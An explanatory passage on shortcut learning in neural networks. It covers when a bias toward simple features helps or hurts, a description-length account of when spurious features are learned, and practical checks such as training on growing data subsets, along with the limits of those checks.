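A preference for simplicity helps when the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious features, and the spurious features do not predict the label well enough to offset this. Fazla and Hashemi derived an inequality for when the preference is harmful early in training, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. They confirmed on synthetic data with two features that a linear model's behaviour changes where the two sides are equal. Under the description-length account, the size of the training set also matters, because a complex spurious feature may become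 worth learning only when there is enough data.

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can check part of this condition in advance, for example by estimating the description lengths of the shortcut and the core feature, then comparing the predicted switching point with the size of the training set. This requires data in which each feature varies separately. Adding a watermark to photographs is easy, but shuffling the shapes of birds without changing anything else is much harder.

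The prediction is also sensitive to small errors when the features are almost equally predictive. In the worked example, if the spurious model wasted 0.15 bits per example instead of 0.6, the first switch would come at 18,000 examples instead of 1,800.

A more direct check is to train the intended network on increasingly large subsets of the data and measure how much it relies on the suspected feature at each size. If reliance is still increasing at the largest size, more data from the same sources may make the problem worse.

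Both checks can miss features that nobody has thought to test. On the face photographs used by Scimeca and colleagues, for example, the known cues did not fully explain the networks' accuracy. Teney and colleagues list as an open problem how to predict, before training, whether an architecture suits a dataset. Even a complete list of features and how easily a network learns each one would not show which will still predict the label after deployment. That requires knowledge of how the data were produced, or labelled examples from the new conditions.
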